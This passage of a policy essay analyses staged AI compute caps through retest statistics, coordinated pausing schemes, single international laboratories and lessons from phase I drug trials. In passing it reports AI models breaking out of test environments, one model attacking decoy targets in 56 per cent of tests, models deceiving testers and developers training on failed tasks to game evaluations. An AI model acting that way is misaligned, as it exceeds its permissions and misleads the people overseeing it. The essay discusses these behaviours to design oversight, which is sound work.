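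The authority should allow retests but count every result. Limiting the number of attempts is the simplest remedy, but banning retests would be unfair because safe models sometimes fail. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, and that safe models pass 90 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 10 per cent. A pass on the first attempt makes the model 90 per cent likely to be safe. If it fails and then passes, the two results cancel out and the probability returns to 50 per cent, so it needs another pass to reach 90. If it fails four times and then passes, it is about 99.9 per cent likely to be dangerous.

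The authority can disregard the first failure only if the test was faulty or the developer has removed the cause. This is the main reason to require an explanation before a retest. Without one, a model with the same fault could pass the retest by chance.

The retest should also use new tasks. Otherwise, a developer could train its model on the tasks the model had failed, which could raise the score without making the model safer. The chance of a wrong pass would then exceed 10 per cent. New tasks help less if the test can't detect hidden aims, because the attempts are then not independent.

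*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes opening the next size to everyone once any model passes. By the same arithmetic, if five companies each submit a dangerous model once, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one passes. With three attempts each, the chance is 79 per cent. An authority that kept this rule should at least require the successful company to explain why its model passed when similar ones had failed.

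### Coordinated Pausing

Under the opposite rule, one failure stops everyone. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme of this kind. Testers first examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers are then told of the failure and pause their own similar work. During the pause, the failed model's developer isolates it, adds safeguards and investigates the failure, preferably with third-party oversight. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

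They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce the pause:

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who permits work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
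| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard the mutual auditor as the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, though they think the law should eventually require pausing. A company bound only by a private contract could pay the penalty and carry on. They concede that the scheme has no track record and that its benefits are so far only plausible.

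If developers agree among themselves to pause when a model fails, the most serious legal concern is competition law. European Union law and the US Sherman Act both restrict agreements between competitors that limit competition, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Developers could reduce the risk by making separate commitments and having an auditor tell the others about a failure. Under a halt, a statute would impose the pause, so developers would not need to agree on it.

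Several practical problems would remain. A developer might release a different version from the one tested, so inspectors would have to compare digital fingerprints of the weights. Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, improves both safety and capability. To keep unused methods from piling up during a long pause, Alaga and Schuett would restrict both capability research and deployment, and limit the data and compute available for safety work that might strengthen the models. Frequent false alarms could also lead people to ignore a real one.

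### When one failure should bind everyone

Coordinated Pausing covers "similar" models but doesn't say how to measure similarity. The cause of the failure is a better guide to who should pause than a model's size or design. If a dangerous ability comes from scale, every developer at that scale probably has a model with the same ability or soon will. If it comes from a particular training method, the developers who use that method should pause. If the failure happened because an engineer left a test environment connected to the internet, competitors need only check their own environments.

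The cause of a failure may be unclear at first. OpenAI's poor containment alone could have explained the July break-ins, but nine days later Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, which made a shared cause more likely.

But more capable models don't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI built a simulated test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-ins, and added decoy targets that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, a stronger model, never did. Unless Astra recognised the decoys, this suggests that better training can remove the behaviour without making the model weaker. If so, pausing every developer might be justified at first, but permanently limiting scale would not be.

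The Fable 5 case raises the opposite problem. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, but the order covered only Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to test other models, because suspending one model does little to protect anyone if weaker models already offer the same help.

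An authority could make this check routine. After a serious failure, it would freeze the next step for everyone and run the same test on every model at that level within, say, 30 days. Developers whose models failed would face the same restrictions, and the others could keep working below the cap. A short limit would also make the rule less tempting to misuse. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might do so to hold its rivals back. The authority should therefore reproduce any failure a company reports before extending the freeze.

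### If nothing passes for years

If no model ever passes, the scheme becomes an indefinite halt, which one reader of *Rolling Thresholds* expected to happen near superintelligence. Officials have a reason to delay, because the public would blame them for approving a dangerous model but might never notice the benefits lost if they refused a safe one.

The plan frees older model sizes from oversight, which protects a company that the regulator treats unfairly as long as other companies advance. But if no company passes, there are no new generations, and the size limit below which models are unregulated stops rising.

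Some designs avoid an endless hold by letting the developer proceed if the tester runs out of time. Under a proposed US framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model if the evaluation missed its deadline. How well this check works would depend on how many testers CAISI has. A company could also gain by submitting a model too complicated to evaluate in time.

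The authority could have six months to approve an application or refuse it in writing, naming the missing evidence. If it missed the deadline, the cap would stay in place and the application would go to a separate panel. AI companies have already asked for more predictable rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the government allowed OpenAI a limited preview of GPT-5.6, the company objected to making that kind of access process the long-term default.

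If every application failed for three years, for example, the panel would need to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault. It could run the same tests on older models that the public had used for years without serious harm. If those failed too, the tests would probably be too strict or would be measuring something other than danger. If the older models passed and the new ones failed, the hold would be working as intended. The panel could then order better tests or more safety research, but it should not raise the cap merely because developers had waited a long time.

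## One supervised run first, or several countries at once?

In the imaginary cycle, one developer trains at the new level while everyone else waits. Governments could instead reserve the first run for an international laboratory, or let several countries and companies train at the new level at once. Letting one developer go first means fewer untested models at a time, but that developer has the strongest model until the others catch up.

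### A laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium of states that would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory. Member countries would ban training above a set limit outside that laboratory, make cloud companies block larger runs, and restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the consortium would lower as algorithms improved.

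The laboratory's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would slowly step up to stronger models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Requiring proof is stricter than any gate discussed so far. Nobody can currently prove a large language model safe, so the laboratory might never get past its first step.

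In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) expect the compute cap to spare the single international laboratory a dangerous race, because nobody else could legally compete with it. Phase 1 of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* includes a similar international project called GUARD. One reader likens the plan to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggests that GUARD could win over the industry by selling shares and access to its models. But shareholders would want stronger models sooner, and avoiding that kind of pressure is a main reason for having a single laboratory.

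### A pilot project among allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a smaller club. The United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together, in five phases:

1. The partners agree on funding and a site, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They train one frontier model as a pilot, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after the run.
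3. If the pilot succeeds, they buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model. They decide whether to continue about every one to two years.
4. Manufacturers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project, which draws in the remaining companies without a formal ban.
5. The project becomes the main place where rival states can inspect frontier AI development.

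The European physics laboratory CERN grew in a similar way, with a separate funding decision for each larger particle accelerator. Phasing lets the partners build trust before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars. However, Belfield's phases raise investment, not a legal cap. The pilot is mainly meant to show that the project can work and to produce a frontier model, so it could do both and still fail a safety gate. An authority that borrowed the sequence would have to add its own conditions for moving from one phase to the next.

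Belfield also ranks three possible hosts on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy. A purely national project ranks first on security, and private projects rank first on feasibility because they already exist. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield acknowledges that experts disagree.

### One run or four

If four developers each make one run at a new level, and each run has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 per cent. A pilot is attractive because a single run carries only a 2 per cent risk. Doctors may give a new drug to one volunteer before the rest for the same reason.

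But the other three developers will want to train too. If they learn nothing from the pilot, the total risk returns to 7.8 per cent once they have finished. If what they learn halves the risk of each later run to 1 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^3, or 4.9 per cent.

| Arrangement | Total risk, independent causes | Total risk, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory trains and nobody follows | 2.0% | 2.0% |
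| Pilot, then three runs with nothing learned | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Pilot, then three runs at half the risk | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Four runs at once | 7.8% | 2.0% |

In the last column, the danger comes from something all four models share, such as their scale, so either every run would end in catastrophe or none would. The order of the runs then makes no difference, because if the runs are dangerous, the pilot itself would cause the catastrophe.

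A pilot is more useful against shared faults that people can survive and repair. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all four developers have the same weakness in their test environments. If they do and they all train at the same time, there will be four break-ins to deal with at once. If one developer runs a pilot first, there will be one break-in, and the other three can fix their environments before they start.

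The table also assumes that a lone project is as careful as each of the four. It might be more careful, since it has no competitors. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a centralised national project without enough caution and security could do more damage to national security than the present system. By the arithmetic above, a lone run with a risk of more than 7.8 per cent would be riskier than four careful ones combined.

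### What the others learn from a pilot

The pilot makes later runs safer only if their developers learn what happened in it, and the consortium's design makes that difficult. Its scientists would work in separate compartments under strict secrecy agreements, and it would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues have a good reason for these restrictions. The laboratory might, for example, find a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, and anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models could make them much stronger.

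Other developers might also learn little from the laboratory's models, because the laboratory would favour new designs whose limits researchers can predict, such as systems that imitate human steps of reasoning. A good result for one of these would be weak evidence about an ordinary language model trained with the same compute. The laboratory would also stay disconnected from the internet, so it would have no evidence from wide public use. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a million people.

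Belfield would share redacted test results with rival states, mainly to reassure them. The results might show that the pilot model had passed, but another developer wouldn't learn from them how to train a model that passes.

Plan A would have companies publish their methods in full. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* wants to restrict publication instead, because somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic would station Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones, and limit advanced knowledge to people with security clearance. Another commenter points out that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and each could secretly use it. One of the plan's authors adds that limits on what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge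 safety cases.

An authority could avoid part of this dispute by sharing only what other developers need to know: how the pilot model failed, which tests caught the failure and how the containment performed. It could withhold the methods that made training cheaper. Lessons about containment should apply to almost any model of similar ability, but lessons about a model's aims may apply only to models with similar training. The authority should therefore choose a pilot that uses the method most of the waiting developers intend to use, even if another applicant has a more promising design.

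### Who may cross the line

The reader who welcomed the consortium's absence from the 2023 treaty draft argued that countries will want to exceed the cap for important projects of their own if it is low enough for everyone to be sure that models just above it are safe. If nobody can be sure, the reader argued, the laboratory shouldn't exceed it either. The reader also thinks people would accept a ban with no exceptions, but not one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group.

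Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a laboratory that began with models of that size would have started at twenty times the limit for everyone else. The dilemma is a strong objection if the danger is a model that no building can contain, but it is weaker if the danger comes from the model's users. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen is much less dangerous in an isolated laboratory than on the open market, so a higher limit for the laboratory can make sense.

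The laboratory would still need its own limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals in which only an international laboratory may train above one threshold, and nobody, including the laboratory, may train above a higher one.

Whoever hosts the pilot also gains an advantage. In the earlier example, the run and its final tests take just over a year, and during that time no competitor is allowed to train a model of the same size. If the host used the new model for its own research, its lead could keep growing even after the others had caught up in compute.

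In Belfield's project, the computers would be in the United States, and the US government would make the final decisions and benefit most. Allies could object or leave. China would be excluded, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high and calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". The plan may be workable for an alliance trying to stay ahead, but it could not serve as the pilot under a worldwide halt, since China would hardly accept a cap that only its main rival could exceed.

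Countries left out might also start their own projects. Belfield suggests that allies excluded by Washington could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that "bridge powers" could build frontier models in partnership, and that they need to do so to protect their sovereignty. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

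A single project also concentrates power. Belfield concedes that merging the other companies into the allied project would reduce the number of frontier developers from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and might impose one approach to training on everybody. The reply is that rising costs already limit frontier training to a handful of very rich companies, and that legislatures and courts could oversee a public project. But oversight matters more when there is no competitor, as Kokotajlo argues in the podcast interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox. He says a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but superintelligence would also be effective in domestic politics.

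### Raising the ceiling together

Plan A involves more than one host. Kokotajlo wants several companies and countries to catch up with the frontier, so that no small group controls all of the most capable AI. He expects this catch-up to happen almost by itself if nobody starts an intelligence explosion and everyone publishes their research.

A common ceiling also gives China a reason to sign. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The tie has to last, because small differences compound quickly when AI drives the economy. By his figures, if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese one by 100 per cent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years.

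Parallel runs make it easier to find the cause of a failure than a single pilot does, because investigators can compare the models. If one of four models deceives its testers and the others don't, investigators can look for what was different about its training. If all four do it, the cause is more likely to be scale or a method they share.

Monitoring is also easier to trust with several developers. Under Plan A, AI systems from other companies and countries watch each model's actions, and people check anything suspicious. A single developer could use only its own models, which might share the fault they were supposed to detect.

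Parallel steps carry the higher risk shown in the last row of the table, and it may be hard to persuade Washington to accept the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects computers linked to the military. He thinks the plan avoids the hard bargaining by giving China much of what it would want. This is a serious problem for parallel steps, because the tie that attracts China requires the United States to give up its lead. American leaders would have to believe that racing was dangerous enough to justify doing so.

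### Regulators of unequal independence

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they do. The weakest regulator can then account for much of the total risk. If three of the four runs in the table each carry a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, but poor supervision raises the fourth run's risk to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe almost doubles, from 7.8 to 15.3 per cent.

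ControlAI's plan also relies on national regulators that would be independent of politicians and could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. A 2025 analysis of how the plan might work in China argues that regulators there probably could not be this independent. They answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from central government, local government and favoured companies, so they might overlook a few omissions in a report at first and eventually ignore a dangerous run.

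Local officials are a particular concern because the state rewards them for growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that was the pride of its province might get similar protection. It could train several models just below the compute limit and merge them after passing inspection.

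The analysis recommends asking for competence, openness and outside oversight instead of independence. China's nuclear power industry already works this way. Its regulators belong to Party-led ministries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities alongside them. Under an AI treaty, foreign experts could also bring equipment and training to local offices and observe what happened there without accusing anyone.

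These recommendations can't stop a government from changing its mind. China has reason to comply now because it depends on foreign technology for advanced chips, but that reason will weaken as it learns to make its own. The evidence comes from other industries, so it can't show how China would treat an AI agreement. The analyst adds that the United States and its leading AI companies may be the bigger obstacle now.

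The lesson applies to every country in a stepwise scheme. Foreign inspectors can check how much compute a company has used without trusting its regulator, but they can't rely on that regulator to decide whether a safety case is good enough, especially if the company is a national champion. Testers from several countries should therefore examine each model together before anyone takes the next step.

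### Pilots first, then a common start

The authority could start with a pilot, in which one developer trains and tests a model at the new compute level. All qualified developers would then start their own runs on the same day. Until that day, the pilot's host could not sell the model or use it to build a successor. Countries could take turns hosting, although the first turn would be the hardest to negotiate.

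Belfield's plan for allocating chips suggests a way to enforce the order. The joint project gets the newest chips first, then passes them on to licensed companies when it moves to the next generation. Everyone else would stay one generation behind, and inspectors would not have to rely entirely on reports of each company's compute use. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single laboratory might slow research, and suggest a coordinated network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would allow more comparisons but make secrets harder to protect.

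Two simultaneous pilots, one American and one Chinese, might be easier to agree on. If each carried a 2 per cent risk and their lessons halved the risk of each of two later runs, the total risk across the four runs would be 1 − 0.98^2 × 0.99^2, or 5.9 per cent. That is one percentage point more than with a single pilot, but neither country would have to let its rival go first, and testers would have two models to compare.

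Each government would want the power to stop the other's run. One extension of the consortium idea would put most frontier compute in a few monitored facilities, where individual states as well as the international body could halt dangerous work. A government might misuse that power to hold back a competitor. To discourage this, the authority could require a country that stops the other's run to stop its own too.

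## What do dose-escalation trials show?

A pilot run followed by a common start resembles a phase I trial, the first stage of testing a new drug in people. Doctors give a small group a low dose and check the results before giving the next group a higher one. Researchers have worked this way for decades, and regulators tightened the rules after two disasters, so the record shows both what raising a risk in steps can prevent and what it can miss.

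### The first dose

To set the first human dose, researchers find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in a suitable animal species, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor, usually at least ten. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims describes this method but thinks it is better to start with the lowest dose that might have any effect than with the highest that seems safe.

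The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines in the European Union, now wants researchers to make both calculations. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), healthy volunteers normally start below the dose at which the drug should become active. Cancer patients often start higher, so that even the first dose might help them. *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin* gives a typical starting dose of one-tenth of the dose that kills 10 per cent of animals.

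### Steps that shrink

Cancer researchers often plan dose increases with a "modified Fibonacci" sequence. The second dose is twice the first, the third is 1.67 times the second, the fourth is 1.5 times the third, and every later dose is 1.33 times the one before. *Guidelines for preclinical and early phase clinical assessment of novel radiosensitisers* explains that the smaller steps at higher doses reduce the chance of jumping from a tolerable dose to a very harmful one.

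The term "modified Fibonacci" covers many different schedules. In *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, Penel and Kramar (2012) reviewed 81 trials that used the term. The median steps multiplied the dose by 2, then 1.5, then about 1.33, but 13 trials had at least one increase well above the planned ratio. Penel and Kramar recommend dropping the term and publishing the doses. An international agreement that promised "small steps" in compute without giving the multiples would be just as open to interpretation.

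Other trials take much larger steps. In *First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity*, researchers testing a COVID-19 vaccine booster raised the dose a thousandfold in four steps of tenfold, tenfold, fivefold and twofold. The steps still got smaller as the dose rose.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets no standard ratio between one dose and the next. Researchers must state in the trial protocol the largest dose increase allowed. They should base this limit on how steeply harm rises with the dose and how reliably they can detect harm before it becomes irreversible. If the amount of drug in the blood might rise faster than the dose, they should consider smaller steps.

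### One volunteer before the rest

EMA also expects researchers to treat one volunteer in each group and wait before treating the others, a practice called sentinel dosing. In each group of twelve, the vaccine researchers watched the first volunteer for 48 hours. They then vaccinated two more at least four hours apart, and then another four. After a second 48-hour wait, they vaccinated the last five. *TRUE-1*, a trial of a snakebite treatment in Kenya, lengthened the wait after the first volunteer from 24 hours to 72 hours later in the escalation.

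Giving the first person a single dose is a weak check on a drug that volunteers will take repeatedly. In *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch*, two volunteers, one on the drug and one on a placebo, completed seven days of treatment before the rest of their group began.

The protocol must also include rules for stopping. In healthy volunteers, researchers stop the trial after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, such as one that puts a volunteer in hospital. Two severe reactions in the same group also stop the trial, even if neither is that serious. If a dose triggers a rule against going higher, researchers may not repeat it, but they may try a lower or intermediate one. They may lengthen the review between groups, but need formal approval to shorten it.

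### The 3+3 design

Cancer trials tolerate more harm, because the patients are seriously ill and the drug might help them. Many use a simple rule called 3+3. *Developing a Bayesian adaptive design for a phase I clinical trial* and *A phase I clinical trial of dose escalation of lobaplatin* describe how it works:

1. Doctors treat three patients at the lowest dose and look for dose-limiting toxicities, side effects that the protocol defines in advance as too severe.
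2. If none of the three has one, the next three patients get the next dose.
3. If one of the three has one, doctors treat three more patients at the same dose. The dose rises only if none of these three has one.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the dose stops rising. Researchers usually treat the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose.

Suppose a dose harms a proportion p of patients. The chance that doctors will go on to a higher dose is:

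chance of going higher = (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

If a dose harms 30 per cent of patients, the chance that the trial moves to a higher dose is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494, or about 49 per cent. The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one is harmed and none of the next three are.

| Patients the dose harms | Chance that the dose rises anyway |
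|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is therefore reliable only against very common harms. It can also be slow. *The Future Glioblastoma Clinical Trials Landscape* notes that many patients may get doses too low to help them, and that a trial may still end at a dose far from the true limit. But the rule is easy to explain to patients and ethics committees, and it needs no software. Wages and Petroni (2018), in *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, found that researchers still used it often, partly because they lacked good tools for the alternatives.

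### Learning from every patient

Under 3+3, results at one dose do not affect estimates for the others. The continual reassessment method combines all the results so far. Before the trial, researchers write down plausible curves that relate the dose to the chance of harm. After each patient or small group, they give more weight to the curves that predicted the result better and recalculate the chance of harm at every dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives two options for the next dose: the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target, or the highest dose whose estimated risk is below that target.

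In an invented trial, doctors use three curves for how the chance of harm rises with dose, and their target is a 30 per cent chance. At doses 2, 3 and 4, the chance of harm is 32, 45 and 55 per cent on the harsh curve, 10, 20 and 30 per cent on the middle curve, and 1, 4 and 9 per cent on the mild curve. With equal weight on each curve, the averages are 14, 23 and 31 per cent. Dose 3 is the highest dose with an average below the target, so the doctors give it to three patients.

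Suppose the dose harms one of the three people who receive it. The probability of that result was 3 × 0.45 × 0.55^2 = 0.41 under the harsh curve, 0.38 under the middle curve and 0.11 under the mild curve. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives new weights of 45, 43 and 12 per cent. The table shows the new estimates for this and two other possible results.

| Patients harmed at dose 3 | Estimated risk at dose 2 | At dose 3 | At dose 4 | Next dose |
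|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 4 |
| 1 of 3 | 19% | 29% | 39% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 27% | 39% | 49% | 2 |

The method depends on the curves researchers choose. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* explains that many researchers have been wary of the method because a bad initial estimate could expose patients to toxic doses. Later versions start at a low dose and forbid an increase right after a patient is harmed.

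The Bayesian optimal interval design is simpler to run. Researchers fix two boundaries before the trial. If the proportion of patients harmed at the current dose is at or below the lower boundary, they raise the dose. If it is above the upper one, they lower it, and in between they stay. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives the formulas, where t is the target rate of harm, a is the highest rate that researchers consider too low to be useful, and b is the lowest rate they consider too high:

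lower boundary = ln[(1 − a) ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ ln[t(1 − a) ÷ (a(1 − t))]

upper boundary = ln[(1 − t) ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ ln[b(1 − t) ÷ (t(1 − b))]

If the target is 30 per cent and a and b are 18 and 42 per cent, the boundaries are 23.6 and 35.8 per cent. If one of six patients suffers harm, doctors raise the dose. If two do, doctors treat more patients at the same dose, whereas under 3+3 they would have stopped.

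Researchers compare such designs in simulations, where they set the true risks and so know which dose is right. *BE-BOIN* tests three interval designs and one based on continual reassessment. On average, the four found the true maximum tolerated dose in only 52 to 56 per cent of simulated trials, even though trials in the first scenario enrolled 68 to 79 patients. When the highest dose was the right one, the reassessment design found it in 87 per cent of trials, compared with 68 per cent for the new interval design. But on average the reassessment design also overdosed about four more patients per trial.

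The aim of these trials is also changing. With older chemotherapy, researchers generally assumed that the highest tolerable dose would work best, but many newer drugs reach their full effect well below it. Since 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has pressed companies to compare several doses and choose the one with the best balance of benefit and harm, and it issued final guidance in August 2024. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes interval designs that search for this "optimal biological dose". An authority could likewise stop raising the compute cap once a further increase would bring little public benefit, even if the models were still passing their tests.

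### TGN1412: ten minutes apart

On 13 March 2006, a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated immune cells directly, and nobody had taken it before. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began ten minutes apart and that each man on the drug received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

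Five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. By the time the first man showed symptoms, most of the others already had the drug in their blood. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed prolonged organ support, and one of these was left with dead tissue on his fingers and toes. Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other five.

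The protocol was much more cautious between groups, with at least 14 days of observation before each planned increase, to 0.5, 2 and then 5 milligrams per kilogram. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found no compelling reason to treat volunteers together apart from speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements. The British regulator had said the timetable was reasonable because of the large safety margin, according to the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*.

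That margin looked generous on paper. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, equivalent to 16 in a person, and the sponsor divided this by 160 to get 0.1. Sims instead calculates how many of the drug's targets on immune cells that dose would occupy. A simple formula gives nearly the same result:

share of targets occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + K)

TGN1412 occupies half of its targets at a concentration of 1.88 nanomolar. The volunteers' first dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, gives an initial concentration of 18.7 nanomolar in the blood. At that concentration the drug would occupy about 91 per cent of its targets, so the dose was close to the drug's full effect. A dose one-hundredth as large would occupy about 9 per cent, which Sims considers a suitable start for a drug that activates the immune system.

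Dividing by 160 helped little because the monkey result was a poor guide to people. Scientists later pointed to differences in the drug's target molecule between human and monkey cells. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of another part of the antibody in activating the cells. The safety margin for compute has the same weakness because the estimated danger level it divides may be badly wrong.

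The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations (Day 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). For higher-risk drugs, the group called for giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The EMA published the first version of its guideline in 2007.

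### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

In January 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, went wrong in a different way. It tested BIA 10-2474, a drug meant to relieve pain and anxiety by blocking an enzyme called FAAH. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm. The researchers then tested repeated doses, and six volunteers took the highest repeated dose, 50 milligrams a day. After five or six days, all six had serious adverse events, and one of them died.

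Each daily dose was half the largest single dose, but five days of treatment added up to 250 milligrams. Treating one volunteer a day ahead of the rest would not have revealed the danger. If one volunteer had completed the course before the others started, the trial might have harmed one person instead of six.

Animal tests had given some warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes deaths as researchers raised the dose to find the most the animals could tolerate, and signs of weakness and poor coordination even at doses below the toxic level.

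The FDA suspended all trials of drugs that block FAAH. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports that a study of another company's drug was on hold from January to December 2016. After investigating for nearly 18 months, American and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 had caused the harm by acting on something other than its intended target, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar effects. Trials slowly resumed, but companies never completed many of them, according to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*.

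The accident prompted EMA to revise its guideline, as the law firm VBB notes in *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017). The new version, which took effect in February 2018, extends the guidance to trials that combine single and repeated doses under one protocol, as the Rennes trial did. Researchers must now set in advance the conditions for moving from one part to the next, and state a maximum length of treatment for each group. Before repeated dosing begins, single doses should normally have produced the drug levels researchers expect from it. Before each dose increase, reviewers should recheck the data from every earlier group, in case someone has fallen ill since the last decision.

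After the revision, delegates at a European meeting still disagreed about when repeated-dose trials need to dose one volunteer before the others and how long the others should wait, according to *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*.

### Applying the rules to compute

An authority that followed the TGN1412 lesson would set its first cap near the lowest level of compute at which danger might appear, instead of the highest level that seemed safe. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is closer to this than a cap of 10^26 FLOP, since models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP already have some dangerous abilities.

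Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the vaccine trial's multiples would give caps of 10^25, 10^26, 5 × 10^26 and 10^27. The modified Fibonacci sequence would take 22 steps to cover the same thousandfold range, or 44 years at two years a step. Small steps are therefore practical only close to the suspected danger. The multiples should apply to effective compute because it can rise faster than raw compute. Doctors likewise take smaller steps when the drug level in the blood rises faster than the dose.

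The first volunteer corresponds to the pilot run, and the wait afterwards corresponds to the part of the dwell time that covers the detection lag. The Rennes trial also shows that short tests can't replace prolonged use, so testers should run the pilot model on long tasks, with many copies working together, before anyone else trains at that level.

EMA's rule on review times would suit the dwell time well. The authority could extend the dwell time on its own, but every government in the scheme would have to agree to shorten it. EMA also judges a dose by the highest exposure in any one volunteer, not by the group's average. The authority should likewise judge a compute level by the most capable model trained at that level.

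The ban on repeating a failed dose is stricter than the fallback rule described earlier, which lets a developer repair its model and try again at the same level. Under the medical rule, after a failure at 10^27 FLOP every developer would have to drop to an intermediate level such as 3 × 10^26. Like a freeze on every developer, this makes sense only if the danger comes from scale, but the fault in BIA 10-2474 was specific to that drug. Judging by the Rennes investigation, finding the cause of a failure could also take far longer than the 30 days suggested earlier for retesting every model at the same level.

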